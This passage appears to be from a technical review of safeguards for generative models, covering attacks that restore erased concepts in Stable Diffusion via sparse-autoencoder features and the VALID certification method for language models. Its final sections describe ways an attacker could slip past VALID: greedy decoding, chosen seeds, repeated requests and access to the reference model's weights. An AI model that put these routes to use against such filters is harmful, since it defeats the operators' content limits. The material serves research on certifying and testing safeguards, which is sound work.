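Their theory includes much stronger claims, such as the incorrect one that an attacker can't recover the concept with any prompt once I(C; X) is zero. Zero mutual information means that pictures have the same distribution whether or not the prompt contains the concept, so a model that drew nudity in 5% of cases for both kinds of prompt would satisfy the condition. The condition also averages over prompts. If half the prompts of each kind always produce a church and the other half never do, the picture reveals nothing about C, but an attacker can choose a prompt that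 always produces a church.

According to a second theorem, the mutual information is at most log(1/(1 − 2e)), where e is the error rate of the best possible discriminator. Fu and colleagues conclude that leakage vanishes as e approaches ½, or chance level, but their formula grows without limit there. The theorem is false, because the formula gives zero at e = 0, where the picture reveals C completely. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, a correct bound is 1 − 2e bits. Even this bound is hard to use, because a trained discriminator may fail where a better one would succeed.

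### Restoring features from the original model

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) intervene inside the denoiser, as Zhu does, but don't estimate a probability. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that describe a model's internal activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned list. By comparing the original and edited models, they find features that respond less to the concept after erasure. They then add a fixed combination of these features to the edited model's activations during image generation.

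They tested six erasure methods and 13 concepts on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The erased concept returned in 40 of the 67 combinations they could audit, including 26 of 28 for objects and nudity but only 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted characters or logos. These counts take the better result from two ways of choosing where to intervene. The more successful way alone restored the concept in 37 combinations. On average, it brought the concept back in 40% of pictures, compared with 2% for random features.

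The intervention was less successful in a fresh test on cats erased with UCE. It worked in 7 of 48 pictures, below the researchers' own threshold for recovery, while random features worked in none. The added features also come from the original model and can make the edited model draw the concept when the prompt doesn't mention it, so the attacker may be supplying some of what the model draws, as with textual inversion. Shi and colleagues note that a failed audit doesn't rule out other interventions, so this method can't certify safety either.

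### A bound for every prompt

The probability that a language model outputs a given text can be limited, whatever the prompt. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) does this by checking each answer before the user sees it. The method is meant for services with a narrow purpose, such as a health chatbot that shouldn't help with tax fraud.

The VALID method combines two models. L is a capable language model that answers the user's prompt x. G is a much smaller reference model that the developer trains from scratch on texts from the permitted domain. G never sees the prompt, so an attacker can't manipulate it directly. It only assigns each finished answer y a probability G(y), which is usually very low for texts outside that domain.

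Suppose L writes an answer y of N tokens, which it had probability L(y|x) of writing. VALID accepts the answer if

log₂ [L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ kN,

where the developer sets the threshold k. In other words, L may find the answer more likely than G does, but only by a limited factor per token. If VALID rejects the answer, L tries again, up to T times in total, and then the system refuses.

Let M(y|x) be the probability that the whole system returns y. If y fails the test, M(y|x) is zero. If y passes, L has at most T chances to write it, each with probability L(y|x), so M(y|x) is at most T · L(y|x). Passing the test also means that L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) G(y). Together these give

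M(y|x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The prompt x doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for every prompt, including one an attacker has optimized. The proof would also work for a soft prompt, as long as the operator still applies the test. The proof doesn't depend on how well L resists attacks.

For example, for an answer of 20 tokens with k = 5 and T = 1, the bound is 2¹⁰⁰ · G(y). If G gives each token a probability of about one in a thousand, or 2⁻¹⁰, then G(y) is 2⁻²⁰⁰ and the bound is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 10⁻³⁰. If G gives each token a probability of one in eight, then G(y) is 2⁻⁶⁰ and the bound is 2⁴⁰, which is greater than 1 and so restricts nothing, as a developer would want for an ordinary answer within the domain.

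The rule also makes attacks harder. A jailbreak normally tries to make the model as likely as possible to write the forbidden text, but if L(y|x) rises above the limit, VALID rejects the text. The attacker therefore has to find a prompt that makes the text likely without pushing L(y|x) above the limit.

### From one text to all forbidden texts

The bound applies to one exact text at a time, and there are vast numbers of ways to write forbidden content. Adding up the bounds for all forbidden texts of length N gives

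T · 2^(kN) · (the probability that G writes any of them).

In the example, this total is below 1 only if G writes forbidden text of that length with probability less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is too small for any tester to confirm by sampling from G.

Emde and colleagues agree that the sum is intractable. They instead define a domain certificate as a limit that holds for each forbidden text separately, and they check it on a finite collection of texts outside the domain. Because the limit applies to each text separately, one of their examples is too optimistic. They suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one response from such a collection per year. With a thousand texts in the collection, that limit would allow about 300 such responses per year.

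### Tight limits and refused answers

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. In each case they set k so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of texts within the domain. With that setting, the bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the texts outside the domain.

In the medical test, L was Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, and G had 184 million. The out-of-domain texts were answers to general-knowledge questions. For the median answer, the bound was about 10²⁴ times smaller than L's probability of giving that answer to its normal question.

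Guaranteeing a limit for every text in the collection reduces usefulness further. With a limit of 10⁻⁵, the system wrongly rejected about 15% of the medical texts. On a benchmark of medical questions, L scored 73.4% without VALID. When only correct answers that VALID would accept were counted, the score fell to 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰. The stricter limit thus removed about a third of the correct answers. Allowing more attempts per request can recover some of them, and the bound grows only in proportion to the number of attempts, T.

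A certificate for a subject also doesn't guarantee safety. G is a small model that may not distinguish a correct medical statement from its opposite, so dangerous medical advice can pass. G also isn't given the question, so an answer that makes sense only in another context can pass too. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower.

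### Attacks on the wrapper

On a hosted service, the bound holds only if the operator calculates L(y|x) for the way the system chooses its tokens. If L always picks the most likely token, it returns the same answer every time, so that answer's true probability is 1. Multiplying the model's ordinary token probabilities would give a much smaller number and could let the answer pass. An attacker who can choose the random seed causes a similar problem. Repeated requests also raise the risk, because a thousand attempts multiply the bound for a text by up to a thousand.

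Emde and colleagues assume that attackers don't have G's weights. An attacker who had them could calculate the bound for any text and look for forbidden texts to which G assigns a relatively high probability, for instance because they use a lot of medical vocabulary. This would help the attacker get closer to the bound but not exceed it, as long as the operator keeps applying the test.

An attacker who has L's weights can run L without the test, as with any output filter, and the bound does not apply to L alone.
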